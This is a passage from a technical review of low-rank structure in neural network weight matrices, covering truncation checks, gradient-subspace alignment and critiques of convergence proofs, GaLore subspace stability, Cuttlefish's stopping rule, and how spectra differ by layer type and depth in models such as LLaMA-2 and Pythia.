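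Yu and Wu compared the two methods on Swin-B, an image classifier, and on a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They removed 33% of the parameters from Swin-B and 20% from the language model, without retraining. "Adaptive" ranks vary between layers according to how much a cut based on activations changes the model's predictions.

| Method | Swin-B accuracy | Language model perplexity |
|---|---|---|
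| Original model | 83.5% | 18.7 |
| Weights, half the directions in every layer | 74.3% | 29.8 |
| Activations, half the directions in every layer | 78.2% | 22.6 |
| Weights, adaptive ranks | 80.2% | 122.4 |
| Activations, adaptive ranks | 81.2% | 22.3 |

Using activations helped in every comparison, but in the image model, choosing a suitable rank for each layer helped even more. In the language model, the adaptive ranks were safe for activation-based truncation but gave very poor results with ordinary truncation, perhaps because they had been chosen for the activation-based method.

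The method needs little data. For Swin-B, 2,000 images gave an accuracy of 81.15% before any retraining, and the full training set of 1.28 million gave 81.22%. But the resulting rank depends on the inputs as well as the matrix, so unfamiliar inputs may need directions that the sampled inputs did not use.

### Variance is also an imperfect guide

Keeping the directions in which activations vary most can also fail badly. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected the activations passing between blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto their main directions of variation.

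| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it. Small disturbances had roughly the same average effect in all 768 directions, even though the variance was concentrated in a few of them.

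Salfati's result doesn't contradict Yu and Wu's, because they compressed the outputs of individual layers, while Salfati truncated the main signal that every later block takes as input. A few directions with very large values can account for most of that signal's variance and make the other directions look negligible.

Hsu and colleagues account for sensitivity by weighting the decomposition with Fisher information, which estimates how strongly each parameter affects the model's predictions. Their method preserves more accuracy on the task than ordinary truncation, though it doesn't necessarily reconstruct the weights more accurately. With it, they could remove a further 9–30% of the parameters from already compact models without losing accuracy.

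### A truncation check

The direct way to find out whether a matrix can be truncated is to truncate it and run the model:

1. Set aside data for the final measurement, separate from any data used to choose the rank. For a fine-tuned model, include examples of the task it was tuned for.
2. Measure the model's average loss on the held-out data. Truncate one matrix to rank r, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the loss again on the same examples. Repeat this for several values of r.
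3. Restore the matrix and remove the same number of singular components at random. Do this several times, since a single draw may happen to include or miss the largest component.
4. Restore the matrix again and add random noise with the same squared norm as the part that truncation discarded.
5. Truncate all the matrices chosen for compression together and measure the loss once more.

If truncation barely hurts performance but removing random directions hurts it a lot, the leading directions account for most of the matrix's effect on this data. If neither hurts performance much, the network hardly depends on the matrix, and its spectrum has little to do with the result. This may be true of Pythia's attention-output matrices. If both hurt performance a lot, the chosen rank is too low.

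Random removal is an easy standard to beat because it discards more energy. Keeping 400 random directions out of 4,096 discards about 90% of the energy on average, while truncating a random square matrix to rank 400 discards only about 69%. Truncation could therefore do better even on an untrained matrix. Step 4 corrects for this by adding noise of the same size as the change made by truncation. If truncation raises the loss more than this noise does, the discarded directions matter more to the network than would be expected from their energy.

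Language-model results are easier to compare as changes in loss than as changes in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a 0.05 rise in loss increases perplexity by about 5%, whatever its starting value. The acceptable rise depends on how the model will be used, but the truncated matrix's rank must also be low enough to save storage.

The matrices need to be tested together because small errors accumulate. When Salfati replaced the whole final block of Mistral 7B with a single linear map of rank 773, perplexity on held-out text rose by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, because each replacement added its own error and changed the inputs that later replacements depended on. A rank that is high enough when only one matrix is truncated may therefore be too low when the matrices around it are truncated too.

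## Checking whether the structure has converged

A truncation test shows that a matrix has low-rank structure at the time of the test. Calling the structure converged also claims that it has stopped changing. The shape of the spectrum, the singular vectors, and what the matrix does in the network can settle at different points in training. A single checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, shows only the shape of the spectrum at one moment.

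### A constant spectrum with rotating directions

For example, a 100 × 100 matrix might have ten singular values of 1 and ninety of 0.01. Its ten strong input directions start along the first ten coordinate axes. During training, each turns through an angle φ towards a different one of the next ten axes, and the weak directions that started on those axes turn by the same angle to stay perpendicular. The output directions do not move.

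The singular values and every measure based on them stay the same at every angle. The stable rank is 10.0, the effective rank is about 16, and a threshold of 0.175 keeps ten values. Detecting the rotation requires comparing directions at two checkpoints.

Let the columns of V and V′ be the r leading right singular vectors at the two checkpoints. The overlap between the subspaces they span is

overlap = ‖VᵀV′‖² / r = (1/r) · Σ cos²θᵢ

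where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The θᵢ are the principal angles, which come from pairing the directions of the two subspaces as closely as possible. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1 and perpendicular ones have an overlap of 0. Two random subspaces of n-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/n, which is 0.1 in this example.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, used this measure to follow the curvature of the loss during training. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, instead uses the distance √(2r − 2Σ cos θᵢ), which is at most √(2r). The table gives both measures for the rotating matrix, along with the size of the weight change relative to the matrix.

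| Angle φ | Overlap | Distance, as share of maximum | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.71 | 100% |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 141% |

At 90°, the matrix shrinks an input along the first axis to 1% of its length, whereas it originally kept that input at full length. The spectrum does not show this change. A similar change may occur in practice, since *GRRR* found that post-training hardly altered singular values even where it altered a model's behaviour.

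Singular vectors can also change while the function stays the same. Within one attention head, rotating the value matrix's outputs and applying the reverse rotation in the output matrix leaves the head's result unchanged. This turns the value matrix's left singular vectors but not its right ones. Gur-Ari and colleagues also sometimes saw single eigenvectors rotate quickly inside a subspace that barely moved. Comparing whole subspaces, on both the input and output sides, is therefore safer than comparing individual vectors.

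### The argument for reading convergence from one checkpoint

For LLaMA-2 7B, Jaiswal and colleagues infer convergence from an argument about the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along perpendicular directions in weight space. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the Hessian has a gap, and the eigenvectors for those large eigenvalues span its dominant subspace. The remaining directions form the bulk.

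The argument has three steps:

1. As training approaches an optimum, the Hessian and its dominant subspace stop changing.
2. The gradient turns into the dominant subspace.
3. The accumulated gradients make the weights low-rank.

If all three steps hold, a steep sorted spectrum in a finished model is a sign that its gradients had settled. Jaiswal and colleagues prove a theorem for each of the first two steps and support the third with an experiment. Hₜ is the Hessian at training step t, Gₜ is the gradient, and Uₜ is a matrix whose columns span the dominant subspace.

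- **Stabilisation theorem.** The eigenvalues of Hₜ and its dominant subspace converge, and their changes from one step to the next shrink to zero.
- **Alignment theorem.** The share of the gradient outside the dominant subspace, ‖(I − UₜUₜᵀ)Gₜ‖ / ‖Gₜ‖, tends to zero.

They make four assumptions. First, the Hessian changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. Second, near the optimum, the loss satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KŁ) condition, which links the size of the gradient to how far the loss is above its minimum. Third, the gap never falls below a fixed size γ. Fourth, the network is "reversible", a property that gives the gradient the form A − BWC and keeps the weights and gradients bounded.

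In the experiment, they trained their 130-million-parameter LLaMA model for 25,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. They compared the gradient subspaces of different checkpoints and plotted the singular values of the weights over the same period. Low-rank structure appeared early and became clearer during training, but only in some matrices. In the down matrix of layer 5, for example, the gradients did not stabilise and the weights did not become low-rank.

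This is direct evidence that the two properties occurred together in one small model. It covers the spectrum of the weights and the directions of the gradients, but the weights' singular directions may still have been moving even though the gradient directions were stable.

### Problems in the two proofs

The stabilisation theorem needs a repair. With φ(s) proportional to s^(1−θ), the KŁ condition is

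φ′(L − L*) · ‖∇L‖ ≥ 1

where L* is the minimum loss and ‖∇L‖ is the size of the gradient. This is a lower bound on the gradient, but the proof uses it as an upper bound.

A standard argument correctly reaches the same conclusion. With a small enough step size η, gradient descent lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖² per step. Because φ is concave, φ(L − L*) falls by at least φ′(L − L*) times that amount. By the KŁ condition, this fall is at least (η/2)‖∇L‖, which is half the distance the weights move in that step. Since φ(L − L*) can't drop below zero, the total distance is finite, so the weights converge, and so does the Hessian.

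The repaired theorem implies little about low rank, because its argument applies to every matrix in the network. The gap only affects how tightly the proof bounds the movement of the dominant subspace. If a matrix has no gap, the theorem no longer guarantees that its dominant subspace settles, but its weights still converge.

A more serious problem is that the alignment theorem's proof needs a lower limit on the curvatures in the bulk to show that the part of the gradient outside the dominant subspace shrinks, but the assumed gap gives only an upper limit. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient's component along a direction with curvature λ by about 1 − ηλ, so the component doesn't shrink at all along a flat direction, where λ is zero.

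Even a correct bound on the bulk part of the gradient would not prove alignment, because alignment depends on the bulk part's share of the whole gradient. The last step of the proof uses only the fact that the gradient's size stays bounded. The whole gradient could still shrink faster than its bulk part, and under the stabilisation theorem the whole gradient does shrink to zero.

Suppose two directions have curvatures 10 and 1, and the gradient starts with equal components along both. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the steep component by 0.5 and the shallow one by 0.95. After ten steps, they are about 0.001 and 0.60 times their starting values. Both components have shrunk, as in the proof, but the gradient now points almost entirely along the wrong direction, the shallow one.

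Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, prove a result that matches this example. They start from the same form of gradient as Jaiswal and colleagues, averaged over a batch:

G = (1/N) · Σ (Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ)

If the A's, B's and C's stay constant, the gradient ends up in the eigenspace with the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian, S = (1/N) · Σ Cᵢ ⊗ Bᵢ, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. In their lemma, the gradient therefore becomes low-rank by losing its components along the steep directions first, whereas in the alignment theorem it moves into those directions.

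### Why gradients often align anyway

Alignment occurs in practice even though the proof fails. Gur-Ari and colleagues trained several image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. With ten classes, the Hessian had about ten large eigenvalues. Early in training, the share of the gradient's squared norm in the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors rose to nearly 1.

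After about 100 steps, this subspace also continued to overlap substantially with its later versions, whereas the overlap for the next ten eigenvectors decayed quickly. A related measure, the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient, reached 0.89 with the Adam optimiser and 0.86 when the training labels were random. The random-label result suggests that alignment doesn't depend on learning anything useful.

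Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether the part of the gradient in the dominant subspace is what reduces the loss. They trained small networks with SGD until the gradient aligned closely with that subspace, then kept only the part of each update inside it. The training loss stopped falling. When they instead kept only the part outside it (the bulk), the loss fell about as fast as with ordinary SGD. The networks were still far from fully trained when they made the switch, with training accuracy of only about 53% in the convolutional network and 69% in the transformer.

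The alignment came mainly from the noise of small-batch training. It quickly disappeared when Song and colleagues used the gradient of the whole training set, and it returned when they restored the noise. The theory of Jaiswal and colleagues does not include this noise.

Song and colleagues use a two-variable model to show how this works. The loss is ½(1000x² + y²) and the step size is 0.0001. At each step, SGD uses this loss with 100xy either added or subtracted at random. The update for x is therefore 0.9x plus or minus 0.01y, and x settles into fluctuations of about 0.023y around zero. The x component of the gradient, 1000x, is then typically about 23 times as large as the y component.

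The steep direction accounts for about 99.8% of the squared gradient, but its updates keep cancelling out, so they produce no lasting progress. Over 10,000 steps, y falls from 1 to about 0.37 while x stays close to zero, so more than 99% of the squared distance between the starting and final points lies along the shallow direction. This undermines step 3 of the argument for low-rank weights, because the accumulated change can lie almost entirely outside the dominant subspace even when nearly every gradient lies in it.

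Later experiments support this distinction. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the updates separately in each subspace and reports that the dominant updates mainly affected stability, while the bulk updates largely determined training speed. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training with only bulk updates from the start often matched or exceeded the accuracy of SGD, but it frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports that dominant-only updates also made the loss stall or diverge in Local SGD, where several machines train separately and periodically average their weights.

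Step size matters as well as noise. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, derive a critical step size for quadratic losses. When alignment is low, steps below this size reduce it further and steps above it increase it. For the earlier example with curvatures 10 and 1 and no noise, their formula gives 2/(10 + 1), or about 0.18. At a step size of 0.19, the steep component changes sign at every step but shrinks more slowly than the shallow one. After ten steps, the steep component is 0.35 and the shallow one is 0.12, so the steep direction accounts for 89% of the squared gradient instead of almost none.

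Noise along the steep directions lowers the critical step size, which helps explain why alignment is common under SGD. Deng and colleagues also show that, if the gap is large enough, there are step sizes at which updates along only the dominant directions raise the loss, while updates along only the bulk directions lower it.

Two other findings limit this criticism. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) studies simple classification problems in which the rows of a weight matrix also align with the space spanned by the top two eigenvectors of that layer's part of the Hessian. A matrix whose rows lie entirely in a two-dimensional space has a rank of at most 2, so this is the kind of link that step 3 needs. But these problems have a few built-in classes, which makes them very different from predicting text.

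Networks can also learn in a small subspace if it is the right one. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) divides the weight space according to how changes in the initial weights affect the trained ones. Training worked in a "stable" subspace of about 300 dimensions, but it failed in the "bulk" subspace unless that subspace had around 4,000. This bulk differs from the Hessian's, so the result doesn't contradict Song and colleagues.

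### From gradient directions to low-rank matrices

A small gradient subspace, as defined by the Hessian, doesn't make a matrix low-rank, and neither do the low-dimensional training paths in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*. For example, adding a multiple of the identity to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix moves the weights along only one direction in the space of all the weights, but the change has 4,096 equal singular values.

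Zhao and colleagues need an extra condition for the same reason. They prove that the gradient approaches rank one if the smallest-eigenvalue subspace is spanned by a single rank-one matrix. Their more general result bounds the gradient's stable rank by half the layer's input dimension, which is a weak limit because a random square matrix already has a stable rank of about a quarter of its full rank.

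Low-rank gradients can also add up to full-rank weights. If the gradient at step i has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in position i on the diagonal, every gradient has rank one, but after n steps their sum is the n × n identity. The sum is sure to stay low-rank only if the gradients' rows, or their columns, all lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. Even then, only the change in the weights is low-rank, and the final matrix still contains whatever remains of its random starting values.

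Adam complicates this further because it rescales each gradient entry separately. Its first update is almost exactly the sign of each entry times the learning rate. For example, an n × n gradient with entries j − i + ½, where i is the row and j the column, has rank 2, but its matrix of signs has full rank n. In a large matrix, two directions still hold about 81% of the energy of the signs, so the update remains concentrated in this example. But a proof for plain gradient descent doesn't automatically apply to Adam.

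Song and colleagues measured a related effect in a small transformer trained on whole-dataset gradients. They split each gradient into a dominant part and a bulk part, then divided the update's movement along each part by the size of that part. With plain gradient descent, the ratio was 0.01 for both. With Adam and momentum, it was 0.0004 for the dominant part and 2.66 for the bulk. Adam therefore shifted the updates strongly towards directions that the alignment theorem treats as negligible.

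Pretraining results also show that restricting gradient updates to low rank is different from restricting the weights to low rank. GaLore saves memory by restricting each update to a low-rank subspace of the gradient, but Zhao and colleagues designed it to change the subspace every few hundred steps so that the weights could still reach full rank. In *Q-GaLore*, Zhang, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) report that a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 15.56 with ordinary training, 15.64 with GaLore at rank 512, and 142.53 when the weights themselves were trained as products of two thin factors.

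The poor result may be partly because such factors are hard to train from scratch, so it doesn't prove that the finished weights can't be truncated without harming the model. GaLore's success isn't evidence that weights are low-rank, either.

### How stable the gradient subspace is

GaLore builds a projection matrix from the leading singular vectors of each layer's gradient and normally recomputes it about every 200 steps. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive projection matrices every 250 steps in LLaMA-130M. In some layers, the similarity approached 1 early and stayed there. In others, the subspace settled only during a particular part of training, and in the rest it kept changing until the end.

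Q-GaLore uses this to save computation. If a layer's similarity stays above a threshold such as 0.4 for several consecutive intervals, the method doubles the time until the next decomposition. For LLaMA-130M, it performed comparably to GaLore with 36.2% of the decompositions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter model would otherwise require 300 updates of ten minutes each, or 50 hours. The same reduction would save about 32 of those hours.

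A cosine similarity threshold of 0.4 is a loose standard for convergence, since it corresponds to an angle of about 66°. The measure can also underestimate stability, because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of half the columns would lower the similarity from 1 to 0 without changing the subspace. A value near 1 is therefore good evidence that the subspace was stable, but a low value doesn't show that it changed.

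Thomas added a control that earlier comparisons lacked. In Pythia-160M, he split one batch of training data in half and computed the top 128 gradient directions from each half, with the weights unchanged. The distance between the two subspaces was 0.725 of its maximum. The distance was only slightly larger, 0.742, between subspaces one refresh interval apart in training, so most of the apparent movement was sampling noise.

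Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible between the two halves. The rest were unstable because the gradient's spectrum had no gap at the cut-off. Near position 128, each singular value was on average only about 0.5% larger than the next, so a small disturbance could change which directions ranked in the top 128. Averaging over more data improved reproducibility only slowly.

Much larger models had the same problem. Across seven sizes of Pythia, the number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 at 70 million parameters to about 21 at 6.9 billion. Further training did not remove the problem either. At five points between steps 1,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-160M, the disagreement between the two halves was lowest early on and then rose. If the leading gradient subspace as a whole were stabilising, the halves should have agreed more closely over time.

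GaLore can still work because many different subspaces capture similar amounts of the gradient. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the projection retained about 67–73% of the squared gradient throughout training, even though each new subspace was almost perpendicular to the last. Q-GaLore's success with less frequent updates is therefore weak evidence that the subspace is stable, since an outdated subspace may still capture enough of the gradient.

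Thomas's results are compatible with some stability in the layers that Zhang and colleagues singled out. A few dozen directions can persist while the rest change from batch to batch. Gur-Ari and colleagues found a similar split in the Hessian, where the top ten eigenvectors spanned a lasting subspace and the next ten did not. But a threshold test might keep several hundred weight directions in a query matrix, and these results give no reason to assume that all of them have settled.

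### Stable rank as a stopping rule

Cuttlefish, the method of Wang and colleagues, measures a form of convergence during training. It starts with full-rank weights and records each layer's stable rank after every epoch (one pass through the training data). In their image classifiers, the stable ranks changed rapidly at first and then levelled off. Once the stable ranks of all the layers chosen for compression stop changing, Cuttlefish replaces those layers with thin factors and continues training.

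Wang and colleagues write the switching condition as

dρ/dt ≤ 0.1

where ρ is a layer's stable rank and t is measured in epochs. Taken literally, a stable rank that was falling by 20 per epoch would pass, because −20 is less than 0.1. The condition needs an absolute value to detect levelling off. A relative limit would also be easier to apply across layers, since a change of 0.1 is 5% of a stable rank of 2 but only 0.01% of a stable rank of 1,000.

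Using the stable rank directly as the new rank removed too much in larger tasks and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the stable rank by the ratio of full rank to stable rank at initialisation. For a layer with a full rank of 512 and an initial stable rank of 200, this ratio is 2.56. If the stable rank levels off at 50, the layer's new rank is 128.

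The table shows results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The third method, spectral initialisation with Frobenius decay, factorises the network before training begins. Wang and colleagues chose its ranks so that the models would be about the same size as Cuttlefish's.

| Method | CIFAR-10 parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 parameters | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
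| Full rank | 11.2 million | 94.41% | 11.2 million | 75.95% |
| Cuttlefish | 2.0 million | 94.73% | 2.6 million | 75.57% |
| Factorised from the start | 2.1 million | 94.38% | 2.7 million | 75.80% |

Cuttlefish removed about four-fifths of the parameters with little or no loss of accuracy, and it cut training time on CIFAR-10 from 0.82 to 0.70 hours. But a network factorised from the start did about as well, without waiting for the structure to converge. Factorising VGG-19 from the start lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100, which Wang and colleagues attribute to factorising too many early layers. In separate tests on ResNet-18, accuracy was highest with an intermediate length of full-rank training.

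These results support using a levelled-off stable rank as a practical signal for when to compress. They don't show that the directions had converged, because the factors kept training after the switch and could still rotate. In the rotating example, the stable rank is constant throughout, so Cuttlefish would switch immediately.

### A convergence check on several checkpoints

Testing for convergence requires at least three checkpoints from late in training, separated by equal numbers of steps. The analyst can then compare the spectrum, the directions and the function in turn:

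1. Compare the sorted spectra, stable ranks and threshold counts. If they are still changing, there is no need to go further.
2. Choose the rank r intended for truncation, and compute the overlap of the leading r input directions between checkpoints. Do the same for the output directions. Compare the results with the random baseline, which is 0.098 for 400 directions out of 4,096.
3. Measure how much of the later matrix W′ the earlier input directions V still capture: ‖W′V‖² divided by the sum of the r largest squared singular values of W′.
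4. In the later model, replace W′ with W′VVᵀ, which restricts it to the earlier input directions, and measure the loss on held-out data. Compare this with the loss after ordinary truncation of W′ to rank r.

Step 3 prevents near-ties from looking like large changes. If the tenth and eleventh singular values are almost equal and swap places between checkpoints, the overlap for r = 10 falls from 1 to 0.9 even if no direction has moved. But the captured energy hardly changes, because the direction that dropped out is almost as strong as its replacement.

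Step 4 directly tests whether the change in directions affects the network's performance. If the earlier checkpoint's directions work as well as the later one's, any rotation between the checkpoints had little effect on performance on this data. If they work much worse, the low-rank structure was still changing in ways that affected performance, even if the spectrum stayed constant.

Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which can make all the matrices seem to have converged. A tenfold reduction makes each update about ten times smaller even if the network still has much to learn. Restarting from a late checkpoint at a higher, constant learning rate shows whether the directions stay in place when the updates are larger. Running two such continuations on different data also provides a control like Thomas's. If the two runs differ from each other as much as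 each differs from the starting checkpoint, much of the movement is probably noise.

When only a model's final weights are available, as with LLaMA-2 7B, a short period of continued training can provide later checkpoints for comparison. This tests whether further training still changes the structure, though it can't show when the structure formed. The training data should resemble the original mixture as closely as possible, since a new task could change directions that were stable on the old one.

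## Comparing layers by type and depth

The checks for truncation and convergence apply to one matrix at a time, and LLaMA-2 7B has 224 projection matrices. Patterns by matrix type and by depth (a block's position between input and output) could help identify which matrices to test first. Researchers mostly agree that query and key matrices have the most concentrated spectra, but they disagree about the attention-output matrix and the early blocks.

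### Findings by type and depth

In LLaMA-2 7B, Jaiswal and colleagues found steep sorted spectra mainly in the query and key matrices. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) plotted the same curves for LLaMA-2 13B, and query and key again had the steepest spectra. It also fitted alpha in LLaMA models with 60 and 135 million parameters, where alpha was lowest in query and key and highest in the three feed-forward matrices. Query and key therefore have the heaviest tails whether "heavy tail" means a steep sorted spectrum or a low alpha.

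Staats and colleagues compared query matrices with attention-output matrices, averaging the spectra over all blocks of each model. The query matrices departed further from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution in BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison doesn't show that query matrices depart further than key or value matrices, which also had clear outliers in the middle blocks of Pythia and Llama.

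The results on depth are more varied. Jaiswal and colleagues found the first and last blocks of LLaMA-2 7B easier to compress than the middle ones. *AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averaged alpha over the matrices in each block of the older LLaMA-7B and found low values in early blocks and higher ones later. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) examined eleven GPT-2-style models in several languages and found that effective rank fell in the last few blocks, most of all in the attention-output and down matrices.

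Two other studies cover newer training recipes. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measured the query-key and value-output matrix products under different amounts of weight decay. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without feed-forward layers and tracked their spectra.

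| Model | Measure | By type | By depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Sorted spectrum | Query and key steep; up and down not | First and last blocks steeper than middle | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Gap in the Hessian | Clear in query, key, output and gate; weaker in value, up and down | Clearer in early and late blocks | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Sorted spectrum | Query and key steep; gate, up and down flatter | No trend reported | He and colleagues |
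| LLaMA, 60 and 135 million parameters | Alpha | Query and key lowest; feed-forward highest | No trend reported | He and colleagues |
| BERT, Pythia, Llama-3.1-8B | Departure from Marchenko–Pastur | Query further from random than output | In Pythia, more outliers in block 20 than in block 2 | Staats and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | Alpha and stable rank, block averages | Types averaged together | Both low early, higher late | Lu and colleagues |
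| Eleven GPT-2-style models | Effective rank | Late fall strongest in output and down | Falls in the last few blocks | Garbers and Oh |
| OLMo-2-1B and Llama-2-style models | Rank of matrix products | Decay lowers query–key more than value–output | Blocks 5 and 15 only | Han and colleagues |
| Models of 6 to 87 million parameters | Stable rank during training | Query and key settle early; content matrices keep gaining rank | No trend reported | Ndubuaku and colleagues |

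### How much of the difference is shape

He et al. fit alpha to the largest half of the eigenvalues. Alpha is then 1 plus the reciprocal of the average logarithm of λ/λ_mid over that half, where λ_mid is the median eigenvalue. The Marchenko–Pastur distribution gives an average of 0.89 and an alpha of 2.1 for an untrained square matrix, and an average of 0.50 and an alpha of 3.0 for an untrained matrix with the proportions of LLaMA-2's feed-forward matrices.

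Before training starts, alpha is already about 0.9 higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices. He et al. interpret the higher feed-forward alphas as a sign of weaker feature learning, but their measure would rank untrained matrices in the same order.

Shape also helps explain a smaller disagreement about the gate matrix. Jaiswal and colleagues count it among the low-rank types, while He and colleagues group it with the light-tailed up and down matrices. The gate and up matrices have the same shape, so a steeper spectrum in gate than in up would be an effect of training. A higher alpha in gate than in query could come from shape alone, and the same model can show both patterns.

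Other differences remain after this test, including the one between the query and value matrices of LLaMA-2 7B, which are both square. The query and output matrices that Staats and colleagues compared are also square.

### The attention-output matrix

Jaiswal and colleagues are inconsistent about this matrix. They say it has a clear Hessian gap and tends toward low rank, but omit it from their list of low-rank types. Staats and colleagues found it closest to random in all three of their models. Garbers and Oh found that it had one of the strongest late falls in effective rank.

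Much of this conflict comes from differences between the measures. A Hessian gap describes the curvature of the loss around the weights, and a weight matrix can have such a gap while its own singular value spectrum still looks random. Garbers and Oh looked for changes between blocks of the same model, so the fall they found in late blocks could start from a nearly random spectrum and still leave it far from low-rank. Staats and colleagues averaged over all blocks, which would dilute a change confined to the last few.

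Individual blocks also differ. In block 10 of Pythia, the attention-output matrix showed no notable overlap with the activations, but in block 15 its leading singular vectors did overlap with them. Staats and colleagues point out that block 15 resembles block 10 earlier in training, when block 10's output matrix had an overlap that it later lost. A description of the attention-output matrix based on one block or checkpoint may therefore not hold for others.

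A matrix's role also depends on the rest of the block. In ordinary transformers, both the attention-output and down matrices write to the residual stream. Ndubuaku and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers, leaving attention-output as the only matrix that does so. The growth in stable rank that they had seen in content-carrying matrices then moved to the attention-output matrix. Because this experiment changed the architecture directly, it is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models. It suggests that an output matrix gains stable rank when it carries more of the content, although the models were tiny by current standards.

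### Early and late blocks

Matrix shape can't explain a trend with depth, because each matrix type has the same shape in every block. The choice of measure can account for part of the disagreement.

Suppose an early matrix has one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.1, and a late one has 300 of 1 and 3,796 of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.175, the test keeps one value in the early matrix and 300 in the late one, so both count as highly compressible, but their stable ranks are 42 and 338. Lu and colleagues could therefore find a higher stable rank in late blocks even where Jaiswal and colleagues find a steep spectrum.

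This doesn't settle the question, because flat middle blocks should then have the highest stable rank, whereas Lu and colleagues describe a general rise towards the output. Their averages combine seven types of matrix, which could hide a peak in the middle blocks. The weights of LLaMA-2 7B are openly available, so anyone could compute both measures for each type and check whether the two trends hold in the same matrices.

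The Pythia result is harder to reconcile. Staats and colleagues saw both fewer and smaller outliers in block 2 than in block 20, so a single dominant value can't account for the difference. But they showed only value and attention-output matrices, and two blocks are too few to tell whether the middle differs from both ends. The models also come from different developers with different data and training settings, and nobody has yet separated these factors.

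The proposed causes also conflict. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that early blocks settle quickly because their inputs are simple and because token embeddings and positional encodings have low-rank structure. They say late blocks receive gradients dominated by task-relevant features, while middle blocks mix signals from many layers. But LLaMA, the model they measured, rotates the queries and keys inside each block instead of adding positional encodings to its inputs, so the argument about positional encodings doesn't fit it.

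Staats and colleagues propose that gradients are weaker in early blocks, which would leave those matrices closer to random. But Adam rescales gradient entries in a way that largely cancels such differences, so a block with gradients ten times smaller can receive updates of about the same size. Neither team tested its explanation by changing the proposed cause.

Garbers and Oh tested whether the depth pattern is useful in itself. They gave a new 24-block model initial weights whose scale and spectra imitated those of trained models. It reached a validation perplexity of 22.24, worse than the 21.68 reached from ordinary random weights. However, their formula concentrated the spectra most in the first block and not at all in the last, so it didn't reproduce the late fall in effective rank. They also used only one random seed. The result is evidence against copying a rough spectral profile, but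 it doesn't show what produces the profile.

### Softmax attention

Softmax turns the scores between tokens into attention weights that sum to one. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that it makes query and key matrices low-rank because only a few tokens receive much weight, which concentrates the gradient in a few directions. They argue that the value matrix receives more diffuse gradients because it handles content after this selection of tokens.

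The gradients themselves don't divide so neatly. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives to token j, xⱼ the input vector of token j, kⱼ and vⱼ its key and value, and gᵢ the gradient at the head's output for token i. Up to a constant factor, the gradients are

value: Σᵢ gᵢ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ)ᵀ

query: Σᵢ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(gᵢ·vⱼ − mᵢ)kⱼ) xᵢᵀ

where mᵢ is the average of gᵢ·vⱼ weighted by aᵢⱼ. The same attention weights appear in both, so if attention to a few tokens were enough to make a matrix low-rank, it should affect the value matrix too. Few tokens per sentence also doesn't mean few directions over a whole training run, since different sentences contain different tokens.

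The formulas do show one asymmetry. If a token puts all its attention weight on a single other token, mᵢ equals gᵢ·vⱼ for that token and the query gradient vanishes, but the value gradient doesn't. Sharply focused attention can therefore stop the query and key matrices from changing while the value matrix continues to learn. This would fit the early settling that Ndubuaku and colleagues observed, but it doesn't explain why the matrices would be low-rank, because a matrix whose gradient vanishes keeps whatever rank it had. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without softmax, which would be the natural test.

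### Gating

Jaiswal and colleagues make a similar argument for the gate matrix. They write that its activation function amplifies a few features, which makes its gradients sparse and concentrates them in a few directions. But a sparse gradient can still have full rank, as a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal does.

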